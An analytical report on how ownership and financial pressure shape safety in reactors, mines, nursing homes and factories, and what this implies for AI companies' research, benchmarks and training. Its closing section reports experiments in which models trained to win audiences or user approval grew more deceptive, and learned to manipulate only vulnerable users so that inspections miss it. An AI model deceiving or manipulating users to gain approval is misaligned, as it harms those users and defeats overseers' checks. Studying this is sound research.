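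Konisky and Teodoro's explanation is partly about money. A private company can often raise its prices to pay for new equipment, but the manager of a city waterworks may need politicians to approve an increase that voters will resent. Penalties are also less effective against public bodies. A fine takes money from the same taxpayers the regulator is supposed to protect, and the Environmental Protection Agency can't realistically shut down a city's only water supply or the US Navy for breaking the rules. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over the environmental damage from its Tellico Dam, but Congress then granted it an exemption.

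This study is weaker than those of reactors and nursing homes in one respect, because it compares different facilities instead of following the same ones through a change of owner. Public hospitals and waterworks often have to serve people whom private companies would avoid, and statistical controls may not fully account for that. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* reports that Konisky warned against treating the results as a simple case for privatisation, which can bring problems such as a loss of accountability. But the results are evidence against the assumption, also built into the prison model, that a public owner will look after the public's interests without outside pressure.

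### Earnings targets, debt and cash

Financial pressure can affect safety even when the owner stays the same. Stock-market analysts publish forecasts of a company's quarterly profit, and the share price may fall if the company misses them. When eBay's profit for the last quarter of 2004 was one cent per share below the forecast, its share price fell by 22 percent. A manager who expects to fall just short can meet the forecast by postponing training or asking staff to work faster.

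Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether more workers get hurt when companies are under pressure to meet earnings forecasts. Their sample contained more than 35,000 yearly workplace injury records from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. Earlier research had shown that companies that meet the forecast exactly or beat it by no more than two cents a share often manipulate their results, so Caskey and Ozel compared these companies with the others. The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees at these companies and 3.69 at the others.

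*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (Caskey and Ozel, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that injury rates were roughly 12 percent higher at companies that met or just beat analysts' earnings forecasts than at other companies. Injuries were more common where these companies had cut discretionary spending, which includes safety training, and where each employee produced more. The link was weaker where unions were strong, where injuries raised a company's insurance costs more, and where the company depended on government contracts, which it could lose through a poor safety record. This pattern makes it more believable that managers neglect safety to meet forecasts, because such managers should neglect it less when injuries cost the company more. But some companies meet a forecast by luck, and the study could not observe what managers intended.

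State ownership does not remove this kind of pressure. A 2021 study of state-owned enterprises in China, described in UCLA Anderson Review, linked higher emissions of toxic gases to pressure to meet earnings targets. The companies seem to have saved money on pollution controls. A government that demands profits from its companies may therefore get some of the same behaviour as a private shareholder.

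A shortage of money has a similar effect. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of listed American companies. When a company's debt relative to its assets rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between companies), its injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6 percent of the average rate. Injuries did not predict later debt, which makes it less likely that accidents were causing the debt.

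Poor managers might both borrow too much and neglect safety, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed some companies' cash flow for outside reasons: a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the price of oil. Each time, injuries tended to fall when cash flow increased and rise when it shrank. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowered injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 percent. Whether one event affected a company had almost no connection with whether the others did, so a hidden cause is unlikely to explain all three results.

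Neglecting safety was often bad for shareholders too. Each standard deviation increase in a company's injury rate was associated with a 6.1 percent lower company value, although this may partly reflect bad management in general. Cohn and Wardlaw argue that safety is easy to cut when money is short because its benefits are slow and invisible. They mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 employees. The US Chemical Safety Board blamed it partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

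Research on other industries mostly links financial pressure to worse safety. Two studies of airlines found that serious accidents were more likely when profit margins were low, and a study of Chinese coal mines linked debt to deaths. The main exception is a paper by Randall Filer and Devra Golbe, which found that American companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that its sample was small and that a company can become more dangerous without breaking a specific rule.

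### Buyouts and stock-market listings

Private-equity buyouts seem to make workplaces safer, despite the pressure of debt and short-term profit targets. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020) studied buyouts of listed American companies between 1997 and 2007. They matched 244 of these companies to about 13,500 workplaces and compared these with workplaces of similar size in the same industries. Injuries fell by 11.1 to 15.0 percent after a buyout. The improvement appeared in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth.

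Surprise inspections also found fewer violations, so the fall in injuries is hard to explain by manipulated records. Job cuts were concentrated in the safer workplaces, so the new owners had not simply closed the most dangerous ones. Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected more information and watched operations more closely. The owners also benefited, because companies whose injuries fell further were more likely to return to the stock market, which is usually the most profitable way for a fund to sell.

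The finding is compatible with the evidence that debt does harm, because injuries fell less after buyouts that relied more on borrowing. Better management seems to have outweighed the effect of debt. The finding is also compatible with the deaths in nursing homes. An employer pays for workers' injuries through insurance premiums, fines, lost working time and higher wages. But a nursing home loses little money when a patient who might have lived dies within three months of leaving, because Medicare has already paid the bill and the family may never suspect that poor care played a part.

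*Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) examines the opposite change, from private to listed ownership, using data on 4,257 American coal mines. A mine's ownership changed either because a listed company bought it or because its existing owner sold shares to the public. After the change, violations that inspectors considered unlikely to cause an accident rose by 57 percent, while the more obviously dangerous kinds did not rise significantly. Output per hour of work rose by 13.2 percent. Listed owners seem to have accepted more small risks in exchange for higher output.

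Many small risks can still add up to deaths. The average mine had 0.022 deaths a year, and Gilje and Wittry estimate that a stock market listing added 0.097, more than four times the average. The size of this effect is very uncertain because deaths are rare and only 68 of the 1,411 companies in the sample were ever listed. It is more believable that listing increased deaths at all, since violations began to rise only after the change of owner and rose most at mines where productivity had also increased most.

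The increase in risk came entirely in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry suggest that distant shareholders can't tell whether profits are down because of the coal price or poor management, so managers who fear for their jobs push for more output. The owner of an unlisted mine knows the business and often lives near the miners, so may care about their safety for its own sake. When the government moved an inspection office farther away, violations rose at listed companies' mines but not at unlisted mines.

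The evidence on analysts is mixed. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed, especially where the analysts worked nearby. Managers of these companies were also more likely to discuss safety with investors. But Cohn and colleagues found that injuries fell most after buyouts of companies that many analysts had followed, which suggests that analysts had been making those workplaces less safe. Analysts may reduce injuries by asking about accidents but increase them by setting financial targets. No study has yet separated these two effects.

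### Who sees the harm, who pays and who can close the plant

Profit did not make reactors less safe, and it made factories safer, but it made some nursing homes and mines deadlier. The industries differ in how easily anyone can see the harm, whether the owner loses anything from it, and whether an outsider can shut the business down.

When a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, its owner and the regulator know at once. But a few extra deaths in a nursing home look like bad luck because many patients are old and ill, and it took a statistical study of millions of patients to reveal them. Making harm more visible can help even if nothing else changes. A study by Hans Christensen and colleagues found that mines owned by listed companies became safer, though less productive, after a 2010 law required those companies to include safety records in their financial reports.

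Making safety visible does little if the owner doesn't lose money when safety is poor. Families could look up nursing-home ratings, but few acted on them, and Medicare's daily payment was the same for good and bad care. Caskey and Ozel found that the same pressure from investors did less damage where injuries would raise the company's insurance premiums or lose it a government contract. An owner also has less to lose if it doesn't expect to stay in business long, which is why Hausman worried about reactors close to retirement.

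A regulator that can close a plant gives the owner a financial reason to fix safety problems. In the example above, a reactor owner who ignores a faulty valve risks losing $480,000 a day, even if the valve never causes an accident. The threat works only if the regulator would carry it out. It is weak against a city's only waterworks, and it would be weak against a private company that had become just as hard to replace. The mines whose inspection office moved away show that inspectors also have to be close enough to notice problems.

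This explanation fits the studies well, but it came after the results, and no single study tests all of it. The industries also differ in other ways, such as how skilled their workers are and how fast their technology changes. The studies by Caskey and Ozel and by Gilje and Wittry offer the best support, because each found differences within one sample of companies or mines, where fewer things vary.

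### How far the results apply to AI

An AI company loses sales when its model goes offline, much as a reactor's owner does when the reactor shuts down. The reactor results suggest that a strong profit motive can improve this kind of reliability, perhaps more than a guaranteed income would.

Other failures are more like poor care in a nursing home. Suppose a chatbot gives slightly bad medical advice to millions of people, and a few become seriously ill. Each case would look like ordinary misfortune, and the company would already have collected their subscription fees. AI companies also know far more about their models than customers or inspectors do. They might therefore do well on the tests regulators ask for and spend less on whatever nobody measures, as the nursing homes did when they hired more registered nurses and cut other staff.

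The studies offer the least guidance about catastrophes. The reactor results cover incidents that happened often enough to be counted, and the independent companies bought plants that others had already designed and built. AI companies replace their systems every few months and make their most important safety decisions while designing and building them, a stage that Hausman's study doesn't cover. The coal mines are the more worrying precedent, because each of the extra risks there seemed unlikely to cause an accident.

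In the coal study, Gilje and Wittry suggest that managers of listed companies take risks because distant shareholders might dismiss them after a bad year. Among AI companies, this pressure should be weaker at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all the other shareholders, and at Anthropic, where a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. Pressure to pay for computing power may matter more. If AI companies behave like those in Cohn and Wardlaw's sample, safety will suffer most when a company has large fixed commitments and its income unexpectedly falls. A company that is falling behind its competitors and expects to drop out may be especially careless, like the owner of a reactor that is about to close.

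Percentages from other industries, such as a 12 percent rise in workplace injuries, don't predict how much more often an AI company would skip a test. But a regulator that can inspect the company and take a dangerous system out of use is likely to be important for AI too. A government laboratory would also need such a regulator, and might be harder to control. If the government considered the laboratory's model essential to national security, ordering the laboratory to switch it off could be as unrealistic as closing the Navy.

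## Which AI capabilities companies develop, measured by research and benchmarks

The studies of reactors, mines and nursing homes concern how carefully owners run existing facilities. Ownership may also affect what people invent. A company has reason to prefer research that it can sell, patent or show to investors soon, and to neglect research whose benefits come late or go to people who don't pay. This is hard to test, because nobody can observe a product that no company tried to develop. Cancer research allows an unusually good test because doctors classify cancers by organ and stage, so economists can see which groups of patients drug companies have passed over.

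### Cancer drugs that take a long time to test

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, studied clinical trials of cancer treatments from 1973 to 2011. American regulators usually approve a cancer drug only if it helps patients live longer. A trial shows this quickly in very ill patients, but takes much longer in patients who would probably survive for years anyway. A private company paid for a 3-year trial for prostate cancer that had spread, while the government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial for early-stage prostate cancer.

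Long trials discourage drug companies for two reasons. An American patent lasts 20 years, and companies usually apply for one when they discover a drug, well before they can sell it. If the trial starts at once, a 3-year trial leaves 17 years of protected sales and an 18-year trial leaves 2. Managers may also care less about the distant future than society does.

Suppose that two drugs would do equal good in each year on the market, but one needs a 3-year trial and the other an 18-year trial. Society counts a benefit as worth 3 percent less for each year of delay, and the benefits last indefinitely. A company earns money only while its patent lasts. The table shows how much more the quick drug is worth than the slow one:

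| Who is choosing | Value of the quick drug compared with the slow one |
|---|---|
| Society | 1.6 times |
| Impatient company (10 percent a year), patent starts at first sale | 4.2 times |
| Patient company (3 percent a year), patent starts at discovery | 10.7 times |
| Impatient company, patent starts at discovery | 19.3 times |

Society also prefers the quick drug, but only slightly. Impatience and the patent rule each make a company's preference stronger than society's, and a company subject to both would hardly consider the slow drug.

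Cancer trials fit this prediction. Budish and colleagues counted nearly 12,000 trials that accepted patients whose cancer had spread, about 10 percent of whom survive for five years. Just over 6,000 trials accepted patients with localised cancer, about 70 percent of whom survive that long. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers are harder to treat with drugs by looking at leukaemias and lymphomas. For these cancers, regulators accept white blood cell count as a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that predicts survival, so trials can be short even for patients who will live a long time. Research on cancers with surrogate endpoints did not fall off as survival times rose. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) adds that between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both mild and deadly blood cancers,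 while for other cancers the gains were mostly among the deadliest.

Public funders also avoided slow projects, but less strongly than private funders did. Trials take longer when patients survive longer. According to The Journalist's Resource, when the five-year survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6 percent fewer publicly financed trials and 13 percent fewer privately financed ones. All six drugs that regulators had approved for preventing cancer depended on publicly financed trials or surrogate endpoints.

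Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long trials. This is the effect of the delay, not of private ownership, since public funders dislike delay too. They couldn't tell how much of the private shortfall came from patents and how much from impatience. Williams told MIT News that the finding "doesn't mean that the private firms are doing anything wrong", given the incentives they face.

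A later study, *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, reports a conflicting pattern. Companies in that study mostly sponsored trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and patients with three of these four often survive for many years. But these cancers are common, and a big enough market can make up for a long trial.

Newer data show a division of labour. SWOG's *In Cancer Trials, Federal & Industry Sponsors Play Complementary Roles* summarises a 2026 study of 11,681 American trials, of which companies sponsored 82 percent. Prevention made up 4.7 percent of federal trials and 1.1 percent of company trials, but companies ran so many more trials that each group ran about 100 on prevention. The difference was clearer in trials that test whether patients can safely take less of a drug. Federal sponsors were much more likely to run these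 trials, and companies have little to gain from showing that patients need less of their drugs.

AI companies can sell a model within months of training it, so the time limit on patents should matter far less to them than to drug companies. The lesson about surrogate endpoints, that researchers choose work where they can show success quickly, applies more directly.

### Replacing workers or assisting them

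Profit can also favour the wrong kind of product when there is no delay. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) models how markets choose between technologies that differ in their externalities and in how far above cost companies can price them. Its rough estimates suggest that the resulting distortions could be substantial in industrial automation, health care and energy.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, apply this idea to AI. They argue that developers invest too little in tools that make workers' skills more valuable. They attribute this to the incentives of developers and employers, the influence of past choices and an ideology that favours automation. The Conversable Economist blog post *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) illustrates the difference between replacing workers and helping them with two examples: telephone switchboard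 operators, whom machines replaced, and the blogger's own job, which the internet made easier by making every cited article available from the desk.

A hypothetical call centre shows how the market could favour the less beneficial tool. An employee there earns $40,000 a year. Software that does the whole job for $30,000 saves the employer $10,000. If the employee's next best job produces and pays only $32,000, the employee loses $8,000 and society gains just $2,000. A different tool helps the employee do work worth an extra $9,000, of which the employer keeps $6,000 and the employee gets $3,000. The employer will pay more for the first tool, although society gains more from the second.

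If the employee's next job also paid $40,000, replacing the employee would be worth $10,000 to society, and the market outcome would be the right one. People who expect displaced workers to find equally good jobs therefore have little reason to share Acemoglu's worry.

The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI*, raises a more basic objection: "I don't know what pro-Worker AI really is". Gans also wants technology to raise welfare and reduce inequality, but doubts that anyone can say which tools are pro-worker. Classifying them is difficult because, for example, software that lets a nurse make a diagnosis raises the value of the nurse's skills but lowers the value of the doctor's. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the free-market think tank AEI, sides with Gans and argues that technology's effects on jobs are too unpredictable for governments to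 steer.

There is little evidence that AI developers favour automation. MIT Sloan describes much of today's corporate AI adoption as aimed at automation, but this concerns how employers use the tools, and many tools can either replace workers or assist them. The problem is also not limited to private owners, since a government ministry ordered to cut its payroll would buy the same software as a private call centre.

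### What companies publish on safety and reliability

Research papers show more directly what AI companies work on. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like) from January 2020 to March 2025. Each paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. Using keywords and an AI model, Strauss and colleagues classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability.

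Credit for each paper is split among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. This gives 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers. Safety and reliability account for 16 percent of the company papers and 12 percent of the university papers, so by this measure companies give the subject slightly more attention than universities do.

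Company safety research concentrates on testing and on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. Companies do both mostly before releasing a model. University researchers publish far more on bias, such as when a model treats people of different races or incomes differently without justification.

The study's best-known figure is that only 4 percent of company papers on generative AI (67 of 1,527) deal with high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The total includes all the study's company papers on generative AI, not just those on safety. The university share is also low, at 6 percent (217 of 3,578). If private ownership were the main reason for the neglect, the university share should be much higher.

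The subjects differ more than the totals do. Dividing Strauss and colleagues' counts by the number of papers from each group gives these rates:

| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Medicine | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 4.6 | 4.2 |
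| Persuasion, addiction and sycophancy | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Copyright | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Relative to their output, companies publish about twice as much as universities on accuracy and about a third as much on misinformation. This fits Trout's distinction between accidents that hurt customers, such as invented facts, and those that hurt other people, such as phishing. But the accuracy comparison is based on only 24 company papers and the misinformation comparison on 8, so a few more papers could change these results.

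The counts also depend on the words Strauss and colleagues searched for in titles and abstracts. For medicine, these included "hospital" and "clinician", so the search could easily have missed a paper that mentions only patients. This probably lowers the figures for both groups.

Published papers are a poor guide to spending, because companies don't publish everything. *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (2026) notes that a company would typically hold back new results to protect its lead. Strauss and colleagues found that publications fell in 2024 at several institutions, most steeply at Google DeepMind, perhaps because it wanted to keep results from competitors. They also found only four papers on moderating and filtering what models produce, although companies use such filters in their products.

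Private ownership may nevertheless help explain the low university figure. Companies hold records of what people ask their models and what goes wrong. Publishing those records could lead to lawsuits and help competitors. Without them, university researchers can test a model in a laboratory but can't easily find out what happens when a million people use it. If this explanation is right, private control reduces research on everyday harm even at institutions that don't seek profit. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give approved researchers access to the records, with some legal protection in return.

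Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' choices both to profit and to a long-standing concern that AI could threaten humanity's survival, which shaped several of the companies and later spread to universities. They regard such dangers as speculative and think that focusing on them draws attention away from present harm. Someone who takes the dangers seriously would view the same figures more favorably, because markets can be expected to neglect preventing a worldwide catastrophe. But alignment research also helps models follow instructions, which customers pay for, so its popularity with companies could reflect either motive.

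### Company influence on university research

Comparing companies with universities works only if universities would choose the same subjects without the companies, which has become harder to assume. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) cites figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that in 2011 about 41 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry and 42 percent into academia. By 2022, the shares were 71 percent and 20 percent.

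Zhao and colleagues compared the methods, tools and datasets in language-processing papers from 2000 to 2022 and found that company and university research had grown more alike. This could mean that ownership has little effect on what researchers study, or that companies now influence university research too. In the second case, the small gap between 4 and 6 percent would understate companies' effect.

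Older studies found AI research narrowing to fewer tasks and methods, especially where companies took part. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) reviews these studies and adds an analysis of more than 9,000 papers published with code. Purely academic teams still worked differently from company teams. Teams that mixed the two chose questions and methods closer to those of industry, and their papers and code were more successful. A young researcher who wants recognition therefore has a reason to work with a company, even if the company doesn't ask for a particular result.

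*Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites earlier work in which company papers were concentrated in computer vision and language processing. Both fields have become large businesses, but they also advanced rapidly thanks to deep learning, the method behind today's models, and drew many scientists with no commercial interest.

In social media research, how often authors have company ties can vary with the topic. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals, and found that 49 percent had an author with recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X through a job, funding or collaboration. Only 20 percent of the articles disclosed such ties. Ties were unusually common in research on why users share false stories, and unusually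 rare in research on how the platforms work.

The first kind of research focuses on users and the second on the companies' products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show the money changed any researcher's topic. Companies may have funded people who were already interested in users' behaviour. Even then, the effect on the field could be similar, because funding helps those researchers publish more and gain influence.

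Companies influence AI research by more than the number of papers they publish. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. Houssard cites a finding that companies built all ten of the largest models in 2023. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that the centre of AI research has moved decisively to private laboratories, which have the data, computing power and engineers that universities lack. If companies neglect a subject, universities can study it, but they can't easily build a frontier model designed around it.

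### What benchmarks test

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. Developers use benchmarks as a proxy for how well a model will work for customers, because they can test a change within hours instead of waiting for customers to try it. Developers also train models on similar tasks, so the choice of benchmarks affects what models become good at.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, examined 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps, for instance by operating a web browser. They used a language model to match a sample of 10,288 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks to a US government database covering 1,016 occupations. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90 percent of the time.

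Computing and mathematics dominate the benchmarks but account for only 7.6 percent of American jobs. Other fields get very little attention, even where people do most of the work on computers:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal work | 70% | 0.3% |

These shares are out of 19,179 examples, which is more than the number of tasks in the sample, probably because one task can belong to several fields. Benchmarks also test a narrow range of skills, mostly finding information and working with computers. They seldom test dealing with other people, which is part of almost every job.

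Wang and colleagues attribute developers' choice of benchmarks to convenience. A programming task is easy to describe, and a computer can check the answer by running the program. It is harder to check whether a manager was right to close a branch, and the answer may not be clear for years. Neither profit nor social need explains the choices well, because the benchmarks omit both management, which employs many well-paid people, and low-paid personal care.

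Testing programming is more justified than the job figures suggest. Wang and colleagues point out that software can do tasks in many other fields, so a model that programs well may also be useful to an accountant. AI companies also employ many programmers, and a model that speeds up their work helps to build the next model. That would be a commercial motive, though it wouldn't show up in a count of occupations.

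The study provides little evidence about the effect of ownership, since university researchers created many of the benchmarks. A team led by Princeton researchers made SWE-bench, a well-known programming test that covers 13 percent of the fields of work in the database. OpenAI made GDPval, which covers 48 percent of the fields, more than any other benchmark in the study. OpenAI also made SWE-Lancer, which covers only 9 percent. Companies also have private tests, which outsiders cannot count.

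Profit may still indirectly affect which capabilities companies develop, by discouraging them from paying for public tests. Williams told MIT News that no single drug company wants to pay to prove that a surrogate endpoint is reliable, because all its rivals could then use it. A good public test of legal work would have the same problem, because a company would have to pay lawyers to write the tasks and grade the answers, and every competitor could use the result. A government or foundation that paid for such tests might therefore influence what AI companies develop at a small fraction of the cost of building a model.

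### Mathematics and other work with little direct revenue

AI companies also do work that they can hardly sell. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. By Alpöge's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. OpenAI has published partial results on two other famous problems, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, according to a November 2026 Yam News report on the seven Millennium Prize problems. The prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis is $1 million, far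 less than the $81.3 billion that Anthropic had just raised by selling shares, according to CBS News.

Protein research at Google DeepMind is an earlier example. Two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the shapes of proteins, a problem biochemists had been unable to solve for half a century. Chesterman and Loy stress that the company conceived, carried out and paid for this research itself. Such cases show that companies sometimes develop capabilities they can't sell directly.

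One possible motive is advertising. A company can use a famous proof to convince customers, investors and potential employees that its models are the best, and a proof is more convincing than a test score. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the day before the Riemann proof appeared, so the proof came too late to raise the price at which the company sold them. But a high share price still helps a listed company when it raises more money or pays its staff in shares.

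Mathematics is also useful for training because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. A developer can give a model millions of problems and reward correct answers without paying anyone to mark them. A model that learns to reason carefully in this way may also write better software, which customers do buy. The Riemann proof was 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language for formal proofs. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that Lean's community certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. Few achievements of comparable importance can be verified so quickly. Wang and colleagues see the same ease of checking behind the choice of benchmarks.

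The people involved may also care about mathematics or want to benefit science. Leading researchers are hard to replace, so a company may have to let them pursue questions that interest them, much as a university does. An outsider can't tell from the proof which motive mattered most. Internal budgets would be better evidence, particularly if they showed whether a company kept paying for mathematics after the publicity faded and the work stopped being useful for training models.

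The first two motives are commercial, so the proof is compatible with a broader version of the profit theory, in which companies also value work that is impressive or easy to check. Mathematicians still benefit from the proof without having paid for it. The broader theory predicts that companies will neglect work that would benefit the public but whose success is slow to measure and brings little prestige, such as following chatbot users for several years to see whether they become dependent on chatbots. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction or on people forming relationships with AI from any of the five companies, but they found none from the six universities either.

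### Chinese, academic and public developers

Neither of the two large studies can show whether other kinds of developer pursue different capabilities. Strauss and colleagues included no Chinese companies or government laboratories, and Wang and colleagues didn't sort their benchmarks by who had made them. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of language-processing patents, which found that companies led in the United States and universities led in China. This suggests that the two countries differ in who does the research, but not necessarily in what they study.

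Comparing Chinese and American companies would not isolate the effect of ownership, because most leading Chinese developers are private too. They also work under different laws and with fewer advanced chips. Any government can steer private companies by buying particular capabilities from them.

Publicly funded developers sometimes choose differently from companies. Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model, was trained on more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which has only tens of thousands of speakers and so offers almost no market. Private companies do some of this work too. In 2022, Meta had already released a translation model for 200 languages, many of them spoken by people with little money to spend. Public funding may still make such work more likely, as it does with cancer prevention.

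Universities can also take up problems that companies have abandoned. Chesterman and Loy give the example of antibiotics, which had come to look commercially unviable. Deep-learning models have since identified compounds that kill bacteria in new ways. A team at MIT found the best-known of these compounds, and needed only a small, specialised model to do it. Capabilities that require a frontier model are much harder to develop without a company's help.

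## What controlled experiments show about training and competing for customers

Researchers have trained AI models to win customers and compared them with the originals to see what the training changed. They have also tested how people respond to chatbots that flatter them or advertise to them.

### Training models to win sales, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive but to stay true to the product description, biography or article.

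For each product, the model wrote two pitches. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 customers with different biographies, who commented on the pitches and chose one. El and Zou trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. Simulated voters and social media users judged the other messages in the same way.

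A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked each message for misbehaviour. A sales pitch counted as misrepresentation if it would probably be unfair or deceptive under American consumer law. One pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't give the material. A campaign statement or post counted as disinformation if it contained any figure missing from the source. This test is narrower than the usual meaning of the word. One post changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. GPT-4o also checked for populist phrases such as "take back" and for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts.

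The table shows how models trained with text feedback performed on 1,024 new products, candidates and articles. A trained model that was only as persuasive as the original would win 50 percent of the contests between them.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales: contests won against the original** | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Misrepresentation, before and after | 0.91% → 1.27% (+39.6%) | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14.0%) |
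| **Elections: contests won** | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% (+26.8%) | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Populist language | 26.69% → 29.87% (+11.9%) | 23.02% → 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| **Social media: contests won** | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% (+188.6%) | 7.78% → 5.53% (−28.9%) |
| Encouraging harm | 1.60% → 1.86% (+16.3%) | 0.98% → 1.37% (+39.8%) |

Misbehaviour rose in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular but contained fewer invented figures. Llama started with far more of them than Qwen, so its rate had more room to fall.

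The percentage changes make some small differences look large. Llama's 14.0 percent rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. Qwen's increase in posts with invented figures is clearer, from about 17 to 49. The paper's abstract also pairs the 14.0 percent rise with a 6.3 percent gain in sales, but that gain came from the simpler training method, which didn't use customers' comments.

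Human participants also found Llama's pitches more persuasive after training. They preferred the post-training pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), almost exactly as the simulation predicted. People reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's judgments and mostly agreed with them, but GPT-4o missed four of the ten messages that the reviewers thought encouraged harm.

It is less clear that the models won by deceiving. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. This time Qwen won 57.8 percent of the sales contests after text feedback, and misrepresentation rose by only 6.0 percent. With the original customers, Qwen had gained almost nothing in sales, yet misrepresentation had risen by 39.6 percent. If deception had sold the products, misrepresentation should have risen more in the experiment where Qwen's sales improved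 more.

With the new audiences, populist language still rose by an average of 19.3 percent and misrepresentation by 18.0 percent. But disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of harm fell by 5.7 percent. Some of the original changes may therefore come from retraining itself, or from quirks of the simulated audience. A model trained on randomly chosen messages would have helped separate these causes, but El and Zou compared their trained models only with the original models.

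Training a model to win an audience's approval can thus make it less honest even when its instructions tell it to be truthful, but how often this happens depends on the model and the audience. The experiment can't show whether AI companies train their models this way. El and Zou also note that real customers can draw on outside knowledge and punish false claims, which might discourage the behaviour. Some companies also restrict such training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI's checks rejected the job on election messages but allowed those on sales and social media.

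### Training on users' approval

Many chatbots let users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a company could train its models on these ratings. Williams and Carroll (2024) tested the effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward, and rewarded models when simulated users approved of their replies. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who were vulnerable to it.

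Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to pick them out and behaved properly with everyone else, which makes the problem hard to find. An inspector who read conversations with 20 randomly chosen users would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

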